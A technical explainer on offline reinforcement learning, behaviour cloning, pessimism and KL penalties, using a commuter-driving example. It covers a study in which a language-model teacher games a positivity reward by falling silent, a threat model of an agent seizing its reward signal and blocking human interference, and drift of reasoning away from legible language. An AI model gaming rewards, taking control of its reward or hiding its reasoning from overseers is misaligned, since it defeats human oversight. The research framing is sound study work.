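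Suppose the network gives slowing a value of 1.0 and keeping speed a value of 1.5, and the driver always slows. The term pushes the value of keeping speed down and the value of slowing up, each with a force of 0.62α. The squared error resists changes to the value of slowing, because the records show what slowing leads to. They contain no examples of keeping speed, so its value keeps falling until slowing has the higher value.

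If the demonstrator sometimes takes both actions, the effect depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one. In a simpler version of CQL, for a single decision, the method lowers each action's value by

α × (new probability/demonstrator's probability − 1).

If the driver slows on 90% of passes and keeps speed on the rest, while a new policy does each on half of passes, the estimated value of keeping speed falls by (0.5/0.1 − 1)α = 4α and that of slowing rises by 0.44α. On average, the new policy's estimated value falls by 1.78α. It would not fall at all if the new policy matched the driver's.

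Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value, with high probability. This bound applies to the policy's average value, so estimates for individual actions that the demonstrator favours can still be too high. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, which the commuter does not.

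CQL's penalty depends on proportions, not counts. Keeping speed on 20 of 200 passes gets the same deduction as keeping it on 2,000 of 20,000, unless someone reduces α as the records grow. If α is too large, CQL underestimates good actions and rejects them along with overrated ones. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes this downward bias and adds that offline reinforcement learning suits large, mixed datasets better than the curated successful demonstrations common in robotics.

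### When rewards beat copying

Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022 and found that the better one depends on the data and the task. They started with the case least favourable to using rewards, in which every record comes from an expert who always acts optimally.

For that case they proved a lower bound. Let S be the number of states, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of a run, and N the number of recorded steps, and suppose no run can earn more than 1. For any learning method, there is an environment and an expert for which the expected shortfall is at least on the order of SH/N. Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than those factors.

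The loss comes from states missing from the records. Suppose there are 100 rare states, and the expert has a one in 10,000 chance of being in each of them at any step. After 10,000 recorded steps, about 37 will still be missing. A new run of 20 steps has roughly a 7% chance of reaching one of the missing states, where the learner has to guess. Rewards don't help because the records contain no rewards from those states either. A learner that can generalise from similar states may do better, but the theorem doesn't assume it can.

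The factor H is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that the length of a task need not matter. They count complete runs, and n runs of H steps contain N = nH steps, so SH/N equals S/n.

Rewards can help once the data or the task departs from this case, for example when the task has few *critical states*. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, each at most ε/H worse than the best one, and the remaining actions are clearly worse. A state without such a large set is critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it along many paths, but it must close its gripper in the right way. The exact direction matters little in a wide tunnel but a lot in a narrow doorway, and every state on a cliff edge is critical.

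Cloning copies the expert's particular choices even where many other actions would work as well. A method that uses rewards can learn to take any of the good actions. Kumar and colleagues proved that one such method does at least about as well as cloning if a run passes through roughly one critical state on average. The proof also requires that the data contain a minimum number of records for every action in every state, and that states occur in the data as often as they would under the best policy.

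This argument holds only if the rewards show which states are critical. A junction bordered by hedges is critical, but it looks the same as open road in records without a collision.

The other favourable case is noisy data. If a slightly clumsy expert sometimes makes mistakes and then recovers or fails, a method that uses rewards can learn what to avoid, while cloning copies the mistakes. With suitable coverage, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with √H for the method that uses rewards, compared with H for cloning expert data.

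They tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot had to open a drawer and grasp an object inside. Each dataset had 5,000 runs. The expert data came from a scripted program, and the researchers discarded its failures. For the noisy data they added noise to the script, after which it opened and closed drawers successfully only 40–50% of the time. These were the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
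|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object out of the way first | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The figures in the last column are much higher than those in the first, but the two columns differ in both method and data. On the same expert data, untuned CQL did no better than cloning, averaging 18% against 22%. Tuning raised its average to 42%. The tuning procedure adjusted the network if the value estimates kept falling or levelled off during training, and it required no extra trials with the robot. The untuned figures cover expert data only, so they don't show how much of the success with noisy data depended on tuning.

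Tuning mattered even more in a medium-sized maze, where untuned CQL reached the goal in 21% of attempts, tuned CQL in 56% and cloning in 53%. When the recorded runs started from more varied positions, tuned CQL reached the goal in 67% of attempts and cloning in 55%. When trained on human demonstrations with a simulated hand, cloning did better than CQL at opening a door and slightly worse at hammering a nail.

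### Comparisons since then

Cloning has improved since 2022, which makes it harder to beat. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with a model that can represent several ways of doing a task matches many established offline methods on older benchmarks. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2024) found that CQL did best when the environment was very random and the data were poor. Cloning and a method that predicts actions from a desired return were preferable with human demonstrations or longer tasks. The finding about longer tasks goes against the 2022 theory, though that theory assumes noisy data with good coverage.

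On near-expert robot data, the two approaches are now roughly level. Kwanyoung Park and Levine (2026), in *MAC-v2*, compared methods that work from camera images in simulation. Their own method, MAC-v2, lets a cloned policy propose several short sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The clone and the two established methods in this table also use action chunking:

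| Task | Cloning | QC | QC-IFQL | MAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can | 97% | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| Fit a square nut | 68% | 55% | 55% | 72% |
| Ten longer tasks | 80% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

MAC-v2's lead on the nut task is well within the variation between training runs. Two older methods that also plan with a learned model of the environment mostly scored zero. Park and Levine suggest that demonstrations in the ten longer tasks nearly all follow one approach, so the clone's proposals are too similar to offer much choice.

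Results on real robots vary more. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) tested each method 30 times on each of three tasks: flipping a plastic bag, placing a straw in a cup, and putting fruit in a pot and closing the lid. Supervised fine-tuning, which is cloning applied to a pretrained robot model, succeeded in 26 of 90 attempts. One offline method succeeded in 13, and the paper's new method in 41, rising to 53 after further practice on the robot. Offline rewards can therefore beat cloning on a real robot, but a poorly suited method can halve the success rate.

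A method can perform poorly even when its value estimates are accurate. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depends more on how a method turns its value estimates into a policy, and on how well that policy generalises to new states, than on the accuracy of those estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method cannot beat cloning, the records may lack the information needed to improve on it, or the value estimates may have fitted chance patterns in the data.

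Many robot developers now combine the two approaches. *RL Token* (2026) describes cloning from large sets of demonstrations as the dominant way to train general-purpose robot models, and reinforcement learning as a way to improve them further through practice. *π∗0.6* (2025) trains such a model on demonstrations, human interventions and the robot's own attempts. It uses *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The model receives each action's advantage as an extra input during training, so developers can later use that input to get better actions. The method still learns by prediction, as cloning does, but it can also learn from failures. It depends on correct labels. *ALIGN* (2026) notes that turning estimated advantages into simple categories can make them noisy, and that a robot model may barely respond to them.

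### Pessimism relative to the demonstrator

None of these comparisons guarantees that a particular policy will be at least as good as its demonstrator. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, ATAC, around that requirement. It trains a policy π together with a *critic*, a function f(s,a) that estimates action values. Two quantities matter:

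- the *gain*, which is the average of f(s,π) − f(s,a) over the records, where a is the recorded action and f(s,π) is the critic's average value for the new policy's actions in the same state;
- the *error*, which is the average squared difference between f(s,a) and what the environment implies, namely the expected reward plus γ times the critic's value for the next state.

For each policy, training finds the critic that minimizes gain + β × error. That critic describes the worst case for the new policy compared with the demonstrator, among cases that fit the data reasonably well. Training then chooses the policy with the highest gain under its own worst-case critic. A small β makes the method more pessimistic because it allows critics that fit the data badly.

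Consider the driver who keeps speed on 10% of passes, and suppose there are only two possible critics. One describes an open junction, where slowing is worth −2 and keeping speed 0. The other describes a hedged one, where keeping speed is worth −10. The records contain no collision, so the first critic has no error and the second has an error of 0.1 × 10² = 10. If the new policy keeps speed on a share p of passes, the totals are

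2(p − 0.1) for the open junction and −8(p − 0.1) + 10β for the hedged one.

The hedged critic has the lower total once p − 0.1 exceeds β, so the policy can gain by keeping speed more often only until the increase reaches β. With β = 0.2, it can keep speed on up to about 30% of passes. With β = 0, it stays at the driver's 10%, and with β above 0.9, it always keeps speed.

### Why the result is no worse for any weight

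The proof first assumes unlimited data. Let J be a policy's expected return, μ the demonstrator's policy and Q^π the true action values of π.

1. If the critic were Q^π, the gain would equal (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)), the true improvement apart from a constant factor. This is a standard identity. It adds up the effect of replacing the demonstrator's actions with the new policy's, one step at a time.
2. Q^π describes the real environment, so its error is zero. Its total is therefore also the true improvement, whatever β is.
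3. Training picks the critic with the lowest total, and Q^π is one of the candidates. The chosen critic's total cannot be higher than the true improvement. Its gain is no higher than its total, since β × error is never negative. The gain is thus a lower bound on the true improvement.
4. For the demonstrator's own policy, the gain is zero under every critic, because it compares the same behaviour with itself.
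5. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case gain of all the candidates, including the demonstrator's. Its gain is at least zero, so its true improvement is at least zero too.

No step depends on the size of β. It affects how much the policy can improve, but not whether it falls below the demonstrator.

At β = 0, the critic does not have to fit the rewards. It can assign high values to whatever the demonstrator does and low values to anything the new policy does differently. If the critics are flexible enough, a policy can avoid a negative gain only by behaving like the demonstrator. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning.

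The proof assumes that the candidate critics include the true action values of every candidate policy, and that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. It also assumes that training finds the best policy and its worst-case critic, which is computationally harder than ordinary cloning.

With limited data, the guarantee has a margin. If V is the largest possible return, d measures how varied the candidate policies and critics are, and N is the number of records, the possible shortfall is of the order of

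V/(1 − γ) × √(d/N) + βV²d/((1 − γ)N),

plus any error from imperfect training. The second term grows with β, so the guarantee no longer covers every weight equally. The junction shows why. If it really is hedged and the 20 recorded passes at full speed were merely lucky, the true critic has an error of 10 on the records. A large β then rules it out, and the policy keeps speed where it should not.

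### Comparing policies with the demonstrator or with zero

Many pessimistic methods, including lower confidence bounds, use *absolute* pessimism. They choose the policy whose own value is highest in the worst case, like the analyst in the hospital example who would treat everyone. Suppose the records fit two descriptions of the world:

| Policy | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 | Worst value | Worst difference from demonstrator |
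|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rival | 4 | 3 | 3 | −6 |

Absolute pessimism chooses the rival, because its worst case is 3 and the demonstrator's is 2. If world 1 is real, this choice does 6 worse than the demonstrator. Relative pessimism keeps the demonstrator's policy, and at worst misses a gain of 1. With enough data and a well-chosen weight, the records would be enough to tell which world is real, and the two approaches would have similar guarantees. Relative pessimism is more useful when nobody knows the right weight. Absolute pessimism makes more sense if the demonstrator's worst case is unacceptable and avoiding it matters more than matching the demonstrator.

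Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with an absolute version of the same algorithm, choosing β separately for each. On a dataset of mediocre and expert runs by a simulated hopping robot, ATAC scored 111.9 and the absolute version 46.5, while the demonstrators averaged 64.7. On one of the hopping datasets, ATAC beat the demonstrator for every β they tried between 0.01 and 10, if they used the best policy saved during training. They suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it until performance drops. This requires trials in the real environment, but none of the policies tried should be much worse than the demonstrator.

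On human demonstrations, however, none of the offline methods matched the demonstrators in any of the four datasets. On records of people turning a pen with a simulated hand, the demonstrators scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and cloning 34.4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' policies were not among the candidates. The candidate policies chose each action from the current state alone, whereas a person may be partway through a plan that the state does not include.

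Newer evidence from *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Seohong Park and Levine, 2026) supports this explanation. The paper uses programs to produce robot demonstrations with the narrow paths and continuous plans typical of people. On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with effectively unlimited new demonstrations. Clones that chose 25 actions at a time, a method called action chunking, did far better. When the scripted demonstrator made a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close. A policy that cannot represent the demonstrator's plans may therefore perform much worse than the demonstrator even at β = 0, where ATAC only tries to imitate.

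## Penalising distance from the demonstrator

ATAC keeps a policy near its demonstrator by evaluating it on the worst outcome the records allow. Developers of language models more often penalise the policy directly for moving away, even when nothing suggests the move is risky. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores each reply. Training also penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, usually the same language model before reinforcement learning began. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this keeps the policy's replies similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

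### Reweighting the reference policy

Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − β × (KL divergence of π from π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of each nat. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference, whereas a high β in ATAC let it move further away.

The problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so R(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every action. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the algebra that leads from there to

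π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one with each action reweighted according to its reward.

Suppose a driver slows at the junction on 90% of passes, keeps speed on 9% and accelerates on 1%, and the reward is the number of seconds saved:

| Action | Reward | Reference | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | −2 | 90% | 84.1% | 51.0% | 0.05% |
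| Keep speed | 0 | 9% | 13.9% | 37.7% | 14.1% |
| Accelerate | 1 | 1% | 2.0% | 11.4% | 85.8% |

Like CQL's penalty, the formula depends on proportions, not counts. It therefore protects against a wrong reward only if the reference rarely takes the overrated action, and even then a large enough error outweighs the rarity, because an action's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a fourth action is mistakenly given a reward of 10, and the reference takes it once in 10,000 passes. With β = 1, its weight is 0.0001 × e¹⁰ = 2.2, while the weights of the other three actions total 0.24. The new policy would take the fourth action about 90% of the time.

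Instead of penalising each unit of divergence, a developer can set a budget that limits the total. A policy that always takes an action with probability p under the reference has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which is 4.6 for accelerating and 9.2 for the fourth action. Giving up an action adds much less divergence. The driver stops completely on about 5% of passes, after hearing a bicycle bell, and a policy that never stops has a divergence of only ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in language models. The usual penalty discourages replies that are unlikely under the reference, but it increases only slightly when a model loses many valid ways of solving a problem.

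### Actions the reference never takes

An action with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero whatever its reward, because its new probability is a product that includes that zero. Any finite budget also rules the action out, as it did for the driver who always slows.

Other measures of distance lack this protection. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. With a limit of 0.1, the policy in the table could move 0.1 of probability from slowing to accelerating. If the driver never mounts the pavement but a faulty reward rates that highest, the policy could mount the pavement on 10% of passes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference is a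 perfect copy of a trustworthy demonstrator.

A KL penalty is therefore the safer choice, provided the reference gives zero probability to what the demonstrator would never do. Neural networks rarely assign zero probability to anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a language model may give a whole reply an extremely small probability, but usually not zero.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

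The main result of Cohen and colleagues concerns a reference that imitates by Bayesian prediction. Such an imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, giving more weight to those that have predicted well.

Suppose the imitator considers two hypotheses, that the commuter stops at red lights and that the commuter ignores them. No recording includes a red light, so the data cannot change their relative weights. If those weights started at nine to one in favour of stopping, the imitator gives driving through the red light at the roadworks a probability of 10%, although the real commuter would never do it. That is a reasonable prediction for someone who has never seen the commuter at a red light. But a policy rewarded for speed can drive through every time for a KL penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

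The imitator is close to the driver in the sense that matters for prediction, since the driver's divergence from it is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. The new policy is fairly close to the imitator, but its divergence from the driver is infinite because it always does something the driver never does. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee that the third is small.

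In the theorem, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. This idealised method of prediction is called *Solomonoff induction*. The proof shows that switching from imitation to seeking reward incurs only a small penalty.

1. Choose an event that has never happened, such as a red light on this route. For every program that predicts the demonstrator, there is a second program that behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
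2. The second program needs extra instructions to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for a plan that reaches a target. If these take 30 bits, its starting weight is at least 2⁻³⁰ times that of the first.
3. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. Taken over all programs, the versions that switch therefore hold at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total weight when the event occurs, or about one part in a billion.
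5. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻³⁰ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most 30 × ln 2 = 20.8. The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it is at most 20.8 nats.

Thirty bits (20.8 nats) is an illustrative figure, since the real length depends on the reward, the event and the programming language. Whatever the length, the bound covers the rest of the agent's life. The first reward-seeking actions may add a lot of divergence from the imitator, but they also raise the probability it assigns to similar actions, so later ones add almost none. Spread over a million actions, 20.8 nats is about 0.00002 nats each. An agent can also copy the imitator, which adds no divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and then use the full 20.8 nats.

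More training data hardly helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and affects it only because events that are simple to describe stop being new once they have occurred. Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of the description of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a date far in the future can have a very short description, and it is certain to be new when it arrives.

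The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within a modest budget, but not that training will find it. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward. It would be welcome if the reward were exactly what people wanted. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

### The teacher that stopped talking

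They looked for a milder form of this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the reference policy for the teacher's lines. The conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.

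The usual constant penalty per nat did not work well. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents spent most of the budget early on establishing a pattern in which the teacher said nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it could not keep the teacher completely silent, but it still spent nearly the whole budget trying.

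GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. In each comparison it usually preferred the teacher that had departed less from Mixtral:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

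A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens in one of every 22,000 or so (e¹⁰) conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Despite this tighter average limit, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because the agent had already used the divergence needed to switch to them and more of the conversation came after the switch. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

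The experiment supports only part of the theory, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and neither it nor the training was strong enough to test the theorem directly. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its high reward is not what makes it simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-seeking plans tend to be simple. The evidence also comes from only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent because it had not learned to earn much reward.

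They propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. It has no practical version yet, and they concede that it would sometimes have to ask instead of acting. Any constraint that keeps a system close to human behaviour may also limit what a more capable system can achieve, because a policy can reach an ordinary goal by means no demonstrator would think of. For example, a chess program can win with moves that none of its teachers would play, and a strong penalty would discourage such moves along with harmful actions.

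### When the reference is too certain

The Bayesian imitator leaves too many possibilities open in new situations, but a cloned neural network can become most certain where it has no data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found the second problem in simulated robots that start from demonstrations and then improve through practice (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022).

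The cloned references describe each movement by a bell curve, whose mean is the most likely movement and whose variance is the uncertainty. The ordinary cloning loss constrains the variance only in recorded states. In other states, the variance fell towards zero as training went on, so the clone predicted a narrow range of movements even where it had no demonstrations to support the prediction.

The KL penalty then forces the new policy to copy the guess. If the new policy's mean movement differs from the reference's by d, and the reference has variance v, the difference adds d²/(2v) nats to the penalty. For d = 0.1, that is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. The penalty's pull on the policy during training also grows in proportion to 1/v, so even a policy that has found a better movement can be pulled back to a bad one.

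Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose mean movements achieved 60% of the best possible performance and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the training updates grew enormously and performance got worse. They also tried lower values, but the numbers became too large for the computer to handle.

In a second test, a simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door. The references all had the same means, which alone opened the door in about 80% of attempts. When the variances came from neural networks, including groups of several networks, the penalty kept the trained policies from succeeding more than 20% of the time, and they later got worse. With variances from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the recorded data, success reached nearly 100%.

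Setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem. The neural references in these experiments already had a floor of about 0.01. A floor prevents the largest penalties, but the variance also has to rise in unfamiliar states so that the policy isn't held to the reference's bad guesses. The Gaussian process's variance does rise there, with a moderate increase in training time. On one task, an epoch took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 instead of 12 with 15,000.

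An overconfident clone might assign a probability close to 1 to driving on when the commuter's car reaches the roadworks, and a strong penalty would keep the new policy close to that. With a well-calibrated reference, the penalty for stopping would be small, but so would the penalty for other manoeuvres. Rudner and colleagues want the robot to explore when the reference is uncertain, which makes sense in a simulator, where a failed attempt does no harm. At real roadworks, the same freedom would let the car experiment where nobody knows what is safe. Better-calibrated uncertainty weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, so something else has to determine what the car does there.

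### Where staying close to people earns more

So far, staying close to the demonstrator has meant accepting a lower score for the sake of safety. In games that involve cooperation, closeness can also raise the score, because other players respond to conventions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a four-way stop sign, where a self-driving car has to follow local customs rather than a solution it worked out by playing against itself.

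"Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search" combined a policy cloned from human games with a program that searches ahead for good moves, and used a penalty of this general kind to keep the search near the clone. In chess, the clone trained on players rated around 1900 predicted those players' moves 53.2% of the time. Adding search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3%, but with the weakest penalty tested it fell to 52.4%. Some settings beat the clone in more than 90% of games while still predicting people better. The clone had missed the planning that strong players do, so some optimisation made its play both stronger and closer to theirs.

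Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each needs support from others to advance. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned entirely by playing against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full game against six human-like opponents. DORA had developed conventions that its opponents did not share.

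Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tied self-play to a policy cloned from human games. On each turn, their program, Diplodocus, repeatedly adjusts every player's policy in response to the others. As the adjustments settle, each policy approaches the familiar formula, with the human clone as the reference and a price λ in place of β:

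new probability ∝ human probability × exp(estimated value/λ).

Diplodocus models the other players using a range of λ values, some high enough to keep them close to the human clone, but chooses its own moves using a low λ. It therefore predicts human-like play from the others and searches for a strong response to it.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores, and they came first and third in a rating of all players. The tie had to remain in place throughout training, because a program that only started self-play from a human policy still drifted away from human conventions.

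This is good evidence that closeness helps when other people's reactions depend on it. It also applies to the commuter, if drivers behind expect the car to slow at the junction. But the tournament cannot show that a penalty prevents rare disasters, since a bad move in Diplomacy loses only points.

### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

In 2025, several developers of *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, removed the KL penalty. Most used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

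*DAPO* (2025) argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the original model, whereas a model learning long reasoning has to move far from it. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. This removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, which is to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model.

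Another reason to drop the penalty is that calculating it requires a second copy of the model. *Magistral* (2025) dropped it because the policy diverged substantially anyway, so the extra computation was hard to justify. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the two copies did not fit into the memory of the two available processors.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared keeping the penalty with removing it after a first stage of training with β = 0.001. With the penalty, the model moved quickly back towards its reference, and its results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving significantly. Even this small β undid some of what the model had learned, so whether a model drifts as *Magistral* reports depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

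Other developers kept the penalty for at least some tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from penalties of different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a penalty because it made long training more stable and preserved variety in the answers. The paper suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning.

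In direct comparisons, the penalty's effect on accuracy varies with the size of the model and how developers apply the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with and without the penalty and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The penalty helped the middle-sized model on all six reported measures, hurt the largest on all six, and had mixed effects on the smallest. When the researchers subtracted the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the training loss, training collapsed at all three sizes. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty postponed such a collapse but lowered accuracy.

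Removing the penalty can also change behaviour that the reward does not measure. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty, on only two sampled answers per question, drifted far, wrote noticeably shorter replies and performed poorly. With GRPO and a small penalty, models tended to give minimal answers, sometimes with no reasoning. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages the loss, which favours short replies. In that case, a stronger penalty would have hidden a fault in the training objective that the developers could correct directly.

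Performance may drop only on tasks other than those used in training. When *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained models to write database queries, DAPO improved on the kind of data used in training but did extremely poorly on a different set of queries. Ordinary GRPO did better on that second set. The usual KL penalty did not fully solve the problem, since a version that used it also gradually got worse there.

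The language of the reasoning may also change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that a reward for correct answers puts no direct pressure on the intermediate steps. They prove that such training can keep improving the reward while the model moves arbitrarily far from human language. Supervised training on written examples keeps the drift within a finite limit.

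They then trained three small models on school mathematics, using DAPO or supervised examples. To measure legibility, they gave other models part of the written reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than the reasoning learned from examples, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour.

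The experiment compares rewards with supervised examples, so it does not show how much of the drift a KL penalty would have prevented. It also used only one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest achievable reward, and they take this as a warning that keeping reasoning legible may reduce performance. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the highest reward requires complete certainty about the best answer, which alone counts as infinite drift by their measure, even if every word of the reasoning stays readable. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people cannot solve, a correct answer after humanlike reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning.

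### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can also make learning slow. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model gives one of the best answers at least once in six attempts. Under a basic reinforcement learning method, the chance of a best answer first falls to almost nothing, even as the average reward rises, because good but inferior answers crowd out the best ones. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this at any strength. The penalty has to be weak to let the policy improve enough, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answers have nearly disappeared.

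Their solution is to use a strong penalty but repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. *Scaling Up RL* had already done this in practice, because the penalty came to dominate training as the policy moved away from its original reference. *ARMOR* likewise makes the best policy so far the reference when training continues.

Resetting changes what the penalty protects. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so after k rounds the exact solution is

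π_ref(a) × exp(kR(a)/β) / Z,

with the *original* reference in the formula. That is the same policy as one round at a price of β/k. At the commuter's junction, one round with β = 4 leaves the model slowing on 84% of passes. After four rounds it slows on 51%, and after sixteen on 0.05%. Every round stays close to the one before, but nothing limits the total distance from the driver.

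## Handing the decision back when the learner is unsure

A learner under a KL penalty still has to pick an action, even at roadworks that appear in none of its recordings. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that can leave the choice to the demonstrator instead.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, models that predicted the action well gain weight at the expense of the others.

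1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a cutoff between 0 and 1.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose there are three models and two actions, and α is 0.2:

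| | Weight | Weight as a share of the running total | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third model (dropped) | 0.1 | 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Imitator | | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The imitator takes action A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.4. A lower α makes it more cautious. With α = 0.05 it would keep the third model too, and the chance of asking would rise to 0.7.

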